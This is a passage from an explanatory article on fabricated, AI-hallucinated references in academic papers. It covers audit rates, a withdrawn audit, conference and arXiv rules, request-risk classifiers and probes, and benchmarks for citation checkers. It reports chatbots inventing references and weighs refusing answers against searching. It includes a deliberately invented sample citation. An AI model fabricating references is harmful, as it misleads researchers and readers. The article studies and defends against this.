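| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Dividing that number by 111 million would not give a meaningful rate, because the 111 million references span almost six years and the 146,932 figure appears to include an extrapolation from the PubMed Central sample to the whole archive.

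The Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, compared with 0.27% in the other audit. The references without identifiers probably explain part of the gap. The larger estimate could also include other changes since 2022, such as more citations to works too new for the databases. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report that their results held up in sensitivity tests, and they consider their estimate a lower bound because they checked only titles and tolerated spelling differences. They also accepted a work if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented work that several papers had cited could be counted as real.

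### What caused a particular reference

Neither audit can prove that a language model wrote a particular reference. The Lancet team could establish that a work was missing from the databases, but not why someone had cited it. They listed careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as possible causes. For example, the same two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. A paper mill can also use a chatbot, so these causes overlap.

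The evidence that models caused the overall increase is stronger. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found more unmatched references in papers and subfields with more signs of AI use, with a correlation of 0.44 across subfields. However, this is evidence about groups of papers. In the example with 1,400 unmatched references, each has a 29% chance of belonging to the increase if nothing else is known about it.

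An author may also cite a fabricated work without using a model. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, note that authors copy references from Google Scholar and reference managers, which may already contain invented entries. They examined 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences and found 295 with at least one non-existent reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

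### How 17.0% became 0.14%

Errors in an audit can look like fabricated references. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to any existing work, and called them "phantoms". After a reader asked how this figure related to the paper's own breakdown of failures, İlter checked the same papers again and withdrew the result in November.

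The first version extracted references from the text of PDF files, which often removed spaces, and the program's rule for recognising a DOI allowed letters to follow the real identifier. If the hypothetical DOI 10.1234/abc.567 was followed by the word "URL", the program could look up "10.1234/abc.567URL", fail to find it and report a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 citations it classified as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way, 33 had been cut short, and only five had the form of a complete DOI.

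Missing spaces also prevented real titles from matching, and the program apparently mistook pieces of tables and captions for references. For the second version, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' LaTeX files, the source text from which they had produced the PDFs, and traced all 939 phantoms:

| What the phantom was | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work, confirmed automatically | 652 |
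| A real work with a metadata error, a web page or similar source, or an entry not checked | 42 |
| An entry reviewed by hand and not judged fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no corresponding entry in the reference list | 208 |

None of the 939 was a fabricated reference. The first program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabrications İlter eventually found.

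The source files contained 9,281 references, of which 9,012 were checkable scholarly works. The new program confirmed 8,645 of these and found 41 real works with faulty identifiers. İlter reviewed the other 326 by hand. Most were real papers or documents such as blog posts and theses. Nine were chimeric, and four could not be traced to any publication. These 13 fabrications make up 0.14% of the checkable references.

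The 95% confidence interval is 0.08% to 0.25%, but this treats the references as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. Without those two papers, the rate would be about 0.02%, so a different sample of 50 surveys could easily give a different result. The rate may also be too low, because İlter compared authors only for the doubtful entries, so the 8,645 references that the program confirmed could include some with real titles and invented authors. İlter made the final judgements with help from Claude, and no second person checked them independently.

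### A false reference with a correct identifier

One of the nine chimeric references cites Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own answers. Madaan and colleagues published the real paper in 2023. The survey gives the paper's correct arXiv identifier but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only checks whether the identifier exists would accept this reference, and a reader who looks up the identifier would find a real paper on the right subject.

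A second chimeric reference, which distorts the details of a paper on CodeMixBench, also includes that paper's correct identifier. Because readers can still find both papers, another grader might reasonably classify the two references as metadata errors, which would reduce the count from 13 to 11 and the rate to 0.12%.

The CodeMixBench entry has two added co-authors. The same two names appear on another entry in that survey, one for which İlter found no record. Another entry gives its author as "The AI Guy". İlter considers separate human mistakes a less plausible explanation for such clusters, but says the clusters do not establish the cause.

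### Why the rates in print are so low

Even the highest of these estimates, 1.91% for SSRN, is far below most of the rates measured when researchers ask closed-book models for references. The main reason is that the denominator includes every reference in a paper, and people find most references themselves or check them before publication. As a rough model:

rate in print = share of references taken from a model × share of those fabricated × share of fabrications that nobody catches

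As a hypothetical example, if authors took 10% of their references from a chatbot, 20% of those were fabricated, and one fabrication in ten survived checking, about 0.2% of published references would be fabricated (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1). Nobody seems to have measured all three rates for the same papers. Some authors use models with web search, which probably fabricate references less often.

Authors probably catch most fabricated references before submission, since later checks remove few of the rest. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Less experienced researchers may catch fewer. On arXiv, papers with hallucinated references had last authors with 62%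 fewer earlier publications than the last authors on comparable papers.

Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers for *GHOSTCITE*, and 41.5% said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.

The share of papers affected is higher than the share of references, because each paper contains dozens of references:

| Audit | Papers | References fabricated | Papers affected |
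|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | Biomedical, early 2026 | 0.014% | 0.36% |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Four collections, August 2025 | 0.21–1.91% | No single figure |
| İlter | 50 surveys on language models | 0.14% | 8% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three conferences, 2025 | Not counted | 2.6% |

### Most flags are wrong at this base rate

A base rate of about 0.2% is a reasonable working figure for published papers, although some fields and repositories are well above or below it. At that rate, 10,000 references include 20 fabrications. If a checker detects 90% of them, its precision depends almost entirely on how often it flags genuine references:

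| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 998 | 2% |
| 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

İlter's second audit shows the same problem with real data. Before the manual review, the program marked 49 references as candidate fabrications. Only five were fabricated, a precision of 10%, even though the program wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the genuine references. It classified the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

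A paper with several flagged references is much more likely to contain a non-existent one than a paper with a single flagged reference. Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 flagged papers by hand and confirmed a non-existent reference in 10% of them. The share was 5% for papers with one flagged reference and 77% for papers with four or more.

### Rules at ICLR, ACL and arXiv

In 2025, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, treated hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics. ICLR (2025) said in November that it had been desk-rejecting papers with such references (rejecting them without further review) and would continue to do so. It would act on a paper flagged by detection software only if one of its chairs found concrete evidence.

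For the 2026 conference, ICLR's organisers used a program that searched for each reference in several databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) acknowledges that the program had "a significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose foreign-language titles had been translated into English by the authors citing them. At least three people therefore reviewed every paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal. ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for all kinds of violations, but did not say how many of these had hallucinated references or how many appeals succeeded.

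The current rule is worded less absolutely. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, a "substantial falsehood" from a language model is an ethics violation that "might lead to desk rejection". Authors must include a section on their use of AI, but ICLR only recommends disclosing its use for finding literature or formatting references.

ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026 because they cited non-existent works. A program flagged the references during checks of the papers' final versions, and senior organisers confirmed that the works did not exist. The organisers later added that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. They reported no mistaken rejections.

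The ACL rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the reference, so the organisers do not have to prove where it came from. The rule is based on the *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), which makes authors responsible for everything they submit. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for ACL conferences, now lists "hallucitations" among the common reasons for desk rejection. Sakai and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ACL 2026, oppose immediate penalties because authors may have copied the entries from elsewhere. They recommend giving authors tools to check their references before submission.

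arXiv has the longest penalty of the three. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Afterwards, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. According to Tay, Dietterich set out the rule in a thread on X and an interview with *Nature*, not on a formal arXiv page.

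Research Information reports that Dietterich's examples of such evidence include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary. A leftover remark is much better evidence of unchecked AI output than a single missing reference, which could come from a faulty database entry. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv does not appear to have published any figures on bans or wrongful accusations.

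Journals have been slower to act. Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in which the Lancet audit found fabricated references. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated references, and considers a correction more proportionate when a paper has only one or two incidental ones.

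## Detecting a risky request before the model answers

Some of the risk of fabrication is visible in the request. A user who asks for five recent papers on an obscure subject is more likely to get an invented one than a user who asks for a single famous paper. Chatbot developers can therefore act before the model produces a false reference, whereas conferences and journals can act only after an author has submitted one. A system that recognises a risky request can search first, add a warning, pass the request to a better model or decline to answer.

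A developer can estimate the risk with a written rule, a classifier applied to the text of the request, or a probe applied to the model's internal activity.

### Rules in Claude's system prompts

The simplest rule is that the model should search, warn the user or abstain when a request asks for references, quotations or recent figures. Such a rule needs no training data, and anyone can read it. Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows how one developer has changed its rules over time in the instructions that the Claude website and mobile apps add at the start of every conversation.

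| Date | Model | Instruction about sources |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Warn the user whenever it cites a particular work |
| October 2024 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | The same, but keep all caveats to one sentence |
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | On niche topics, avoid citing particular works |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Neither the warning nor the ban |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Use search or another tool to find missing information |

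In 2024, if Claude Sonnet 3.5 cited something in its answer, it had to tell users that it had no access to search or a database and "may hallucinate citations". Another rule depended on the request. If a user asked about something so obscure that the information was "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", Claude had to end its answer with a reminder that it might hallucinate.

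That threshold resembles the one in the theorem by Kalai and his co-authors, which concerns facts that appear only once in the training data. But a model can't count how often a fact appears online, so it has to rely on an internal signal of familiarity, which may be misleading when an author's name is familiar but their papers are not.

A warning doesn't make the references more reliable, and it helps only if the user then checks them. Under the stricter February 2025 rule, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to decide whether to withhold citations based on the request alone. If a user asked for papers, books or articles on a niche topic, it was to describe what it knew about the topic, cite no particular works, and explain that it could not provide them without search or a database.

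Three months later, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 contained neither rule. It did include an instruction to check messages for false presuppositions if Claude was uncertain. That instruction would apply to requests like Schwartz's in *Mata*, which assumed that supporting cases existed.

By April 2026 the emphasis had moved to tools. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 to call a tool that could supply missing information before asking the user for it, and to search again if the first results were irrelevant. Users can turn web search on or off in the settings, and Anthropic also lists this option in the prompt for Claude Opus 5. A blanket statement that Claude has no access to search would therefore often be false, but the old warning would still be accurate for a user who has turned search off.

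The published prompts are incomplete. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) includes a description generated by Claude Fable 5.1 of further instructions that Anthropic adds when certain features are on, including guidelines for web search and citations. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but it means that Claude may have a citation rule even if the published text contains none. The published prompts also don't apply when developers use Claude through its API or researchers test it that way. The prompts show what Anthropic wanted Claude to do, but they include no measurements of how often it did so.

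A rule that flags prompts containing words such as "cite" or "references" will miss some risky requests. In Naboulsi's experiment, about a third of the post-trained models' answers contained a bad citation even when the prompt had not asked for citations. The rule would also flag a request for the reference for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which almost any model can supply.

### HalluciBot

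A trained classifier can, in principle, pick up patterns that a short rule leaves out. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, built one called HalluciBot at the bank J.P. Morgan. They created its training labels in four steps:

1. They took 369,837 questions with known answers from 13 public datasets.
2. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question in five different ways.
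3. GPT-3.5 answered the original and the five rewrites once each, which produced about 2.2 million answers.
4. If any of the six answers was wrong, they labelled the original question risky.

They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the label from the question and a tag for its format. The trained model, HalluciBot, can score a question without running a large model.

The label is strict. If GPT-3.5 has a 10% chance of getting each of the six versions of a question wrong, and its answers are independent, it has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of making at least one error, which is enough for the question to count as risky.

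On 22,854 test questions, HalluciBot had an accuracy of 69.5%. It caught 82.6% of the risky questions, and 70.3% of its flags were correct. Because 59% of the test questions were risky, a program that flagged every question would catch all the risky ones, and 59% of its flags would be correct. HalluciBot's F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 76.0%, only slightly higher than the 74.4% that program would get. The published figures also imply that HalluciBot flagged about half of the safe questions.

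Watson and colleagues also used HalluciBot to decide how to handle flagged questions. For 948 flagged open-ended questions, rewording changed HalluciBot's verdict to "safe" in 9.7% of cases, while switching to a format that supplies a relevant passage did so in 60.0%. This fits the advice to search first. However, the figures count changes in the classifier's verdict, and the classifier's input includes a tag showing that a passage is available.

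HalluciBot is also poorly suited to requests for references. About 94% of its test questions were multiple-choice, where the model picks from a list and doesn't have to compose a title. Its labels describe GPT-3.5, so a developer would have to repeat the procedure for a current model.

### Which features make a question risky?

Some of the same researchers later studied which properties of a question are associated with wrong answers. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used the same 369,837 questions but a newer model, GPT-4o. A language model marked each question for 17 linguistic features, and GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of it. A question counted as safe if no answer was wrong, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

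The table gives odds ratios from a regression on these categories. A value above 1 means that questions with the feature tended to be riskier.

| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lacks specific details | 2.38 |
| Has complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Uses negation | 1.36 |
| Contains rare words | 1.10 |
| Sets contextual constraints | 1.05 |
| Names a person, place or other entity | 1.01 (not significant) |
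| Is clearly answerable | 0.33 |

For example, if a specific question has a 20% chance of being risky, its odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 2.38 gives 0.595, or a 37% chance.

Watson and colleagues recommend making a question more specific by adding a time, a place or an entity. Their own table supports this advice only indirectly, since questions that already had constraints or named entities were no safer than the rest. They describe the results as associations, not causes. The odds ratios also come from a version of the regression that does not adjust for the dataset, so differences in difficulty between datasets could account for part of them. However, the main effects kept their direction when the researchers left out one dataset at a time.

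For references, the advice may even be harmful. When Zhao, Tang and Qian added a range of years to their requests, the share of references they could confirm as real fell sharply. The two results are compatible because a date or place in a factual question helps to identify the one answer the user wants, while in a request for references it can exclude works the model could have cited correctly. A classifier trained on ordinary questions could therefore learn to treat a constraint as a sign of lower risk, even in requests for references, where it should indicate higher risk.

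### HaluGate's easier question

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a tool from the makers of a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its first stage is a classifier that decides whether a request calls for fact-checking at all. It takes about 12 milliseconds, and had an accuracy of 96.4% on validation data.

That figure isn't comparable with HalluciBot's 69.5%, because the task is much easier. Each of the 50,000 training examples got its label from the type of dataset it belonged to. Examples from question-answering and similar datasets count as needing a check, while stories, programming tasks and requests for opinions do not. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish "When was Einstein born?" from "Write a poem about autumn", but it doesn't predict whether the model will answer the first one correctly.

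What happens next depends on whether the model has used a tool:

- If the request is not factual, HaluGate passes the answer through.
- If it is factual and a tool has returned information, HaluGate compares the answer with that information.
- If it is factual and there is no such information, HaluGate labels the answer "unverified" by default.

An application could use the third path to warn people about references written from memory, but the same label would appear on the answer about Einstein's birthday. A request for an essay with sources also combines a writing task with a factual one, and the datasets on vLLM's list contain mostly one or the other.

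### Reading the model's internal state

A text classifier uses only the words of the request, but whether a title is obscure depends on what a particular model has learned. A probe can use that information through the model's hidden states, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token in the request. Once the model has processed the whole request, and before it starts answering, the probe uses some of these numbers to predict whether the answer will be wrong.

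In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, to predict whether an answer would be good or bad from the hidden state of the last token in the request. Across 15 kinds of task, including question answering, translation and summarising, the probes were right 84.3% of the time on average, with 74% for dialogue and 96% for number conversion. The researchers labelled an answer good or bad only when three automatic measures agreed, so the test probably left out many of the harder cases.

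Asking the model whether it could answer a question accurately was much less useful, because it nearly always answered yes. A probe was also fast, taking 0.05 seconds per request, compared with 3.4 seconds to generate an answer.

One of their experiments is fairly similar to a request for a recent document. They gave the model BBC News headlines and asked for more details about each story. Half the stories were from 2020, which the training data probably covered, and half were from 2024, after the model's release. A probe told the two groups apart about 80% of the time, even though the researchers had matched the headlines for length and meaning. A system could use this signal to search whenever a user asks about something the model has probably never seen. But the probe predicted only the age of the story, not whether the model would make up the details.

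### Ten answers instead of one

A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) therefore trains a probe to predict how often the model is wrong. Most researchers instead train a probe on one answer per question, labelled right or wrong.

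They let the model answer each question ten times, with its normal randomness, and use the share of wrong answers as the target:

target = (number of wrong answers) / 10

If seven of the ten answers are wrong, the target is 0.7. The researchers prove that this share has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the model's true error rate on the question. It is still a rough estimate. If the true error rate is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. But a single label would be off by at least 30 points, because it can only be 0 or 1.

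The second change concerns which parts of the request the probe uses. A standard linear probe may average the hidden states of all the tokens, so a key name counts no more than "the". Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probe learns a vector *q* and uses it to give each token a weight. If *h*ⱼ is the hidden state of token *j*, its weight is

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q*·*h*ₖ)

The probe sums the hidden states using these weights, then converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1. Suppose a request has only three tokens, and *q*·*h* is 2 for an author's name and 0 for the other two. The name gets a weight of e²/(e² + 2), or 79%, compared with 33% under simple averaging.

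The researchers tested five open models with up to about 9 billion parameters on questions from SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. They also trained probes that read the finished answer, which allows a comparison between detection before and after the model answers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Method | When | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
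|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether it can answer | Before | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe | Before | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Weighted probe, one answer per question | Before | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighted probe, ten answers per question | Before | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Weighted probe, ten answers per question | After | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On average, detection before the answer was about 4 points worse on SQuAD and 7 points worse on HotpotQA, but there was almost no difference on Natural Questions. On SQuAD, the gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma 4 E2B to 10.8 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Most of the improvement over the linear probe came from the weighting, and the ten answers added only 2 or 3 points.

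The HotpotQA figures may be less reliable. In five of the ten comparisons between the two kinds of training label, the scores are identical to two decimal places on a 100-point scale. That is unlikely for probes with different training targets, so some of the figures may be copies.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that early detection works best for short, tightly constrained answers, and that reading the answer helps more as answers become longer and harder. A request for ten references calls for a long answer, but their only test with long answers used a simpler version of the probe on three older models. The AUROC was 0.56 to 0.67 before the answer and 0.56 to 0.65 after it, so probing early worked about as well as probing later, but neither worked well.

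All three main datasets also came with a passage containing the answer, and the instructions told the model to use it. The probes therefore predicted whether a model would misread a text it had been given. A closed-book model asked for a reference may instead have no correct title to retrieve, and the internal signs of that failure could be different.

A probe needs access to hidden states, so only a model's developer or someone running an open model can use one. Users of ChatGPT or Claude have to rely on what the company provides.

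### On an unfamiliar dataset

The biggest weakness of these detectors is that they often fail on questions unlike those in their training data. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for every combination of model and dataset, so their results measure how well a probe performs on familiar material.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested how their detection method performs on unfamiliar material. The method inserts a few learned vectors into the model's input, which make the hidden states more informative for a linear probe. It worked well on familiar data. For Qwen3 32B, for instance, it raised the AUROC on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 0.76 to 0.87 when the probe could read the answer. In eight of nine comparisons, the method applied before the answer still beat a linear probe that read the answer.

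The researchers then trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two datasets and tested them on a third.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Linear probe | Probe with extra vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MedQA (multiple-choice medicine) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.57 | 0.52 |

All six scores are between 0.51 and 0.63, and most are little better than guessing. The detectors in this test may have used the answer as well as the question. If they did, a detector given only the question would probably do no better.

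Ji and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2024. A probe trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering, which is worse than chance. But a probe trained on question answering was right 79% of the time on a set of questions not used in training. A detector may therefore transfer to new material if the task stays the same.

The researchers did not test any of the classifiers and probes described here on requests for references, so the scores don't show how well they would detect a request that leads to a fabricated citation. The transfer results are a reason to expect poor performance without further training.

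A developer could adapt the ten-answer method to this problem. The model would answer each request for a reference ten times, a program would look up the references in bibliographic databases, and the probe would be trained to predict the share that were fabricated. However, the probe would also learn from the program's mistakes. For example, if the program accepted chimeric references as real, the probe would learn to classify the requests that produced them as safe.

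### One score for ten references

Even a perfect detector of this kind would produce a single score per request. The score can inform whether to search, which model to use, whether to warn the user and whether to answer. It can't identify which references are false, because the model hasn't written them yet. If the predicted fabrication rate is 30%, the system can tell the user that about three in ten references are likely to be false, but someone would still have to check every reference.

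Lists also complicate the choice of what the detector should predict. Suppose an answer counts as wrong if it contains at least one fabricated reference. If each of ten references independently has a 5% chance of being fabricated, the chance of a wrong answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 20% per reference, it rises to about 89%. For long lists from a weak model, nearly every request would get a high risk score, and the score would barely distinguish the worse requests from the others. Training the detector to predict the share of fabricated references avoids this.

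### Searching, warning or refusing

How much a false alarm harms users depends on what the system does after it flags a request. Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests would lead to a fabricated reference, and a detector has the same error rates as HalluciBot had on its test questions. It would flag 248 of the 300 risky requests, but also about 356 of the 700 safe ones, so only 41% of its flags would be correct. If the system searches the web after each flag, the users who made those safe requests wait a little longer, but if it refuses to answer, they lose an answer that would have been fine.

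The right threshold for acting therefore differs between responses. Let *p* be the chance that the answer contains a fabricated reference. In an invented example, a search takes 10 seconds, and a fabricated reference wastes 600 seconds of the user's time. If searching prevents the fabrication, it saves time on average when

600*p* > 10

or when *p* is above 1.7%. If refusing a request that the model would have answered correctly costs the user 300 seconds, refusing saves time when

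600*p* > 300(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above 33%. To use thresholds like these, a developer needs a detector whose scores are accurate as probabilities. AUROC doesn't measure that, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

Given these numbers, there is little reason to build a sophisticated detector when search is available. Most measured fabrication rates for references written from memory are well above 1.7%, so a simple rule to search whenever a user asks for sources would lead to nearly the same decisions as a detector. Search does not prevent every fabrication, but in tests by Fan and colleagues it removed about four fifths of the reference failures on research questions. Commercial chatbots already determine automatically when to search, but how often they search varies widely.

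A good detector would be more valuable where search is unavailable and the only options are a warning, a refusal or a guess. Warnings are easy to add, but they lose their value if they appear on every answer. In vLLM's example workload, about 35% of requests are not factual. When no tools are available, HaluGate would mark the answers to most of the other 65% as unverified, whether or not they were correct. None of the researchers behind these detectors measured how people respond to needless warnings.

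There is some evidence on needless refusals, but it comes from a model's own abstentions on short factual questions. In the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions prevented a wrong answer. A detector that flags half of all safe requests would do much worse.

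## Checking the references after the model answers

Output-side verification checks each reference separately, so it can identify the false ones. It can also wrongly label a real paper as an invention.

### One reference, step by step

Suppose a chatbot gives this invented reference:

> Lindqvist, A., and Moreau, C. (2017). Shade Trees and Pavement Temperature in Humid Cities. *Journal of Street Forestry*, 9(2), 41–58. doi:10.1234/jsf.2016.031

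The reference is chimeric. Its DOI belongs to Okafor's 2016 article, "Shade Trees and Street Temperature". A typical check has five steps:

1. The checker splits the text into authors, year, title, journal and DOI.
2. It looks up the DOI. The DOI works, but the registered title is Okafor's.
3. It searches several databases for the cited title. None has it, and the closest record is again Okafor's article.
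4. It compares the two. The titles share four of nine distinct words, a similarity of 0.44, and the authors don't match at all. If the title counts for 70% and the authors for 30%, the score is 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.31.
5. It flags the reference and shows the evidence, because the DOI contradicts the title and authors and no database has the title.

If a reference has no DOI and the databases have no record of it, the checker should pass it to a person, because it could be a real thesis or technical report.

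An error in the first step, splitting up the reference, affects all the later ones. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* uses an open language model, gpt-oss-20b, for this step. Reading the publisher's own data instead does not always help. *Testing Our Foundations* examined reference errors in computing education papers and found that the most frequent problem was a mismatch between the publisher's machine-readable data and the printed reference.

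Teachers can follow similar steps by hand, as *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends for computing dissertations. It suggests flagging a reference immediately if its DOI fails, its link is dead or no record matches its title. A failed DOI is a sound reason to flag a reference, but a dead link may belong to a real page that has moved.

### 2,526 references with known answers

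HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, measures how well such checks work. It contains 1,036 genuine references, nearly all to papers from five machine learning and AI conferences in 2021–2023, and 1,490 with a deliberate or documented error. The errors are of 14 types, grouped by how much work a person needs to find them:

| Work needed | Types of error |
|---|---|
| One check | Invented DOI; non-existent venue; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; year in the future |
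| Comparing several fields | Real authors with an invented title; real title with another paper's authors; wrong venue; preprint cited as a conference paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; missing co-authors |
| A closer search | Title wrong by one or two words; realistic but wholly invented paper; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

The main comparison uses 1,119 of these references, 606 of which contain errors. The language models judged each reference from memory, except in the row with database tools.

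| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database tools | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

The DOI lookup rarely flags a genuine reference, but it catches only 21.8% of errors, even with simple added checks for impossible years and placeholder names. Fewer than half of the genuine references have a DOI, and many of the false ones have a working DOI.

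DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detect fabricated references at almost the same rate, but DeepSeek also flags more than four times as many genuine ones. Small models can flag even more. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged at least 94% of the genuine references, so their high detection rates are very little evidence that they can tell fabricated references from genuine ones.

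These rates can change over time, even under the same model name. In May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a detection rate of 78.1% and a false positive rate of 12.7%. In September, the same model name, prompt and settings gave the rates in the table. The wording of the prompt also affects the rates. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt lowered GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21%. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, dates from April 2026, so today's leading models may do better.

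### Swapped authors and almost-correct titles

For most models, the hardest errors to detect were real titles paired with another paper's authors and real titles with a word or two changed, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". Claude Opus 4.7 caught 94% of the swapped authors, but GPT-5.1 caught 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 11%. A model can detect these errors without looking up the paper only if it has memorized the exact author list or title.

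Some of HALLMARK's altered titles differ from the real one only in a hyphen, an article or British versus American spelling. A checker should ignore such differences because human authors often introduce them, so missing an altered title is not always a serious failure.

It is unclear how common the hard types are in practice. Kim and colleagues classified 72 false references from published audits and found that 40 were wholly invented, three had swapped authors, and five had altered titles. In *Testing Our Foundations*, however, 17 of 30 hallucinated references combined a real title with wrong details, and all 17 included some made-up author names. If that pattern is typical, a checker that compares only titles would miss more than half of hallucinated references.

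Kim and colleagues also tested checkers on real chatbot output, using 341 journal references from the study by Walters and Wilder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each caught 96% of the wholly invented articles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 35%. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each caught at most 3 of the 12 references with the wrong authors. These references came from ChatGPT in 2023, and newer models may make different mistakes.

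### Why one missing record is weak evidence

GPT-5.1 caught more errors when it could search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, but it also flagged nearly half of the genuine references. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match.

Each database covers only part of the literature, so this rule produces many false alarms. Suppose each of three databases independently lacks 35% of genuine papers. The chance that at least one lacks a given paper is

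1 − 0.65³ = 0.73

but the chance that all three lack it is only 0.35³, or 4%.

The researchers tested this without a language model. A program searched the three databases for every title and applied different rules to the same results:

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
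| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule greatly reduces false alarms but misses three quarters of the errors, mainly because most of the false references use a real paper's title or something close to it. A good checker therefore also has to look for contradictions, such as a DOI that belongs to another paper or a record that lists different authors.

This explanation accounts for only part of GPT-5.1's result. The model wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references without tools, so the searches added less than 7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clearer example, because in May its false positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call a reference-checking program.

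A failed search can also look like a missing record. During the tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key. In a separate comparison, a checker with poor access to its databases failed to finish at least one lookup for 53.7% of references. Proper keys and slower requests reduced this to 10.0%. İlter intends the label "not checked" for such cases.

The false alarms also affect some authors more than others. Kim and colleagues averaged the false positive rates of 18 checkers for genuine papers from each conference. The rate was 44% for ICML, 36% for ICLR and 32% for NeurIPS, but only 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. None of the references to papers from the first three conferences had a DOI, while all of those from the other two did.

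### Recent papers look invented

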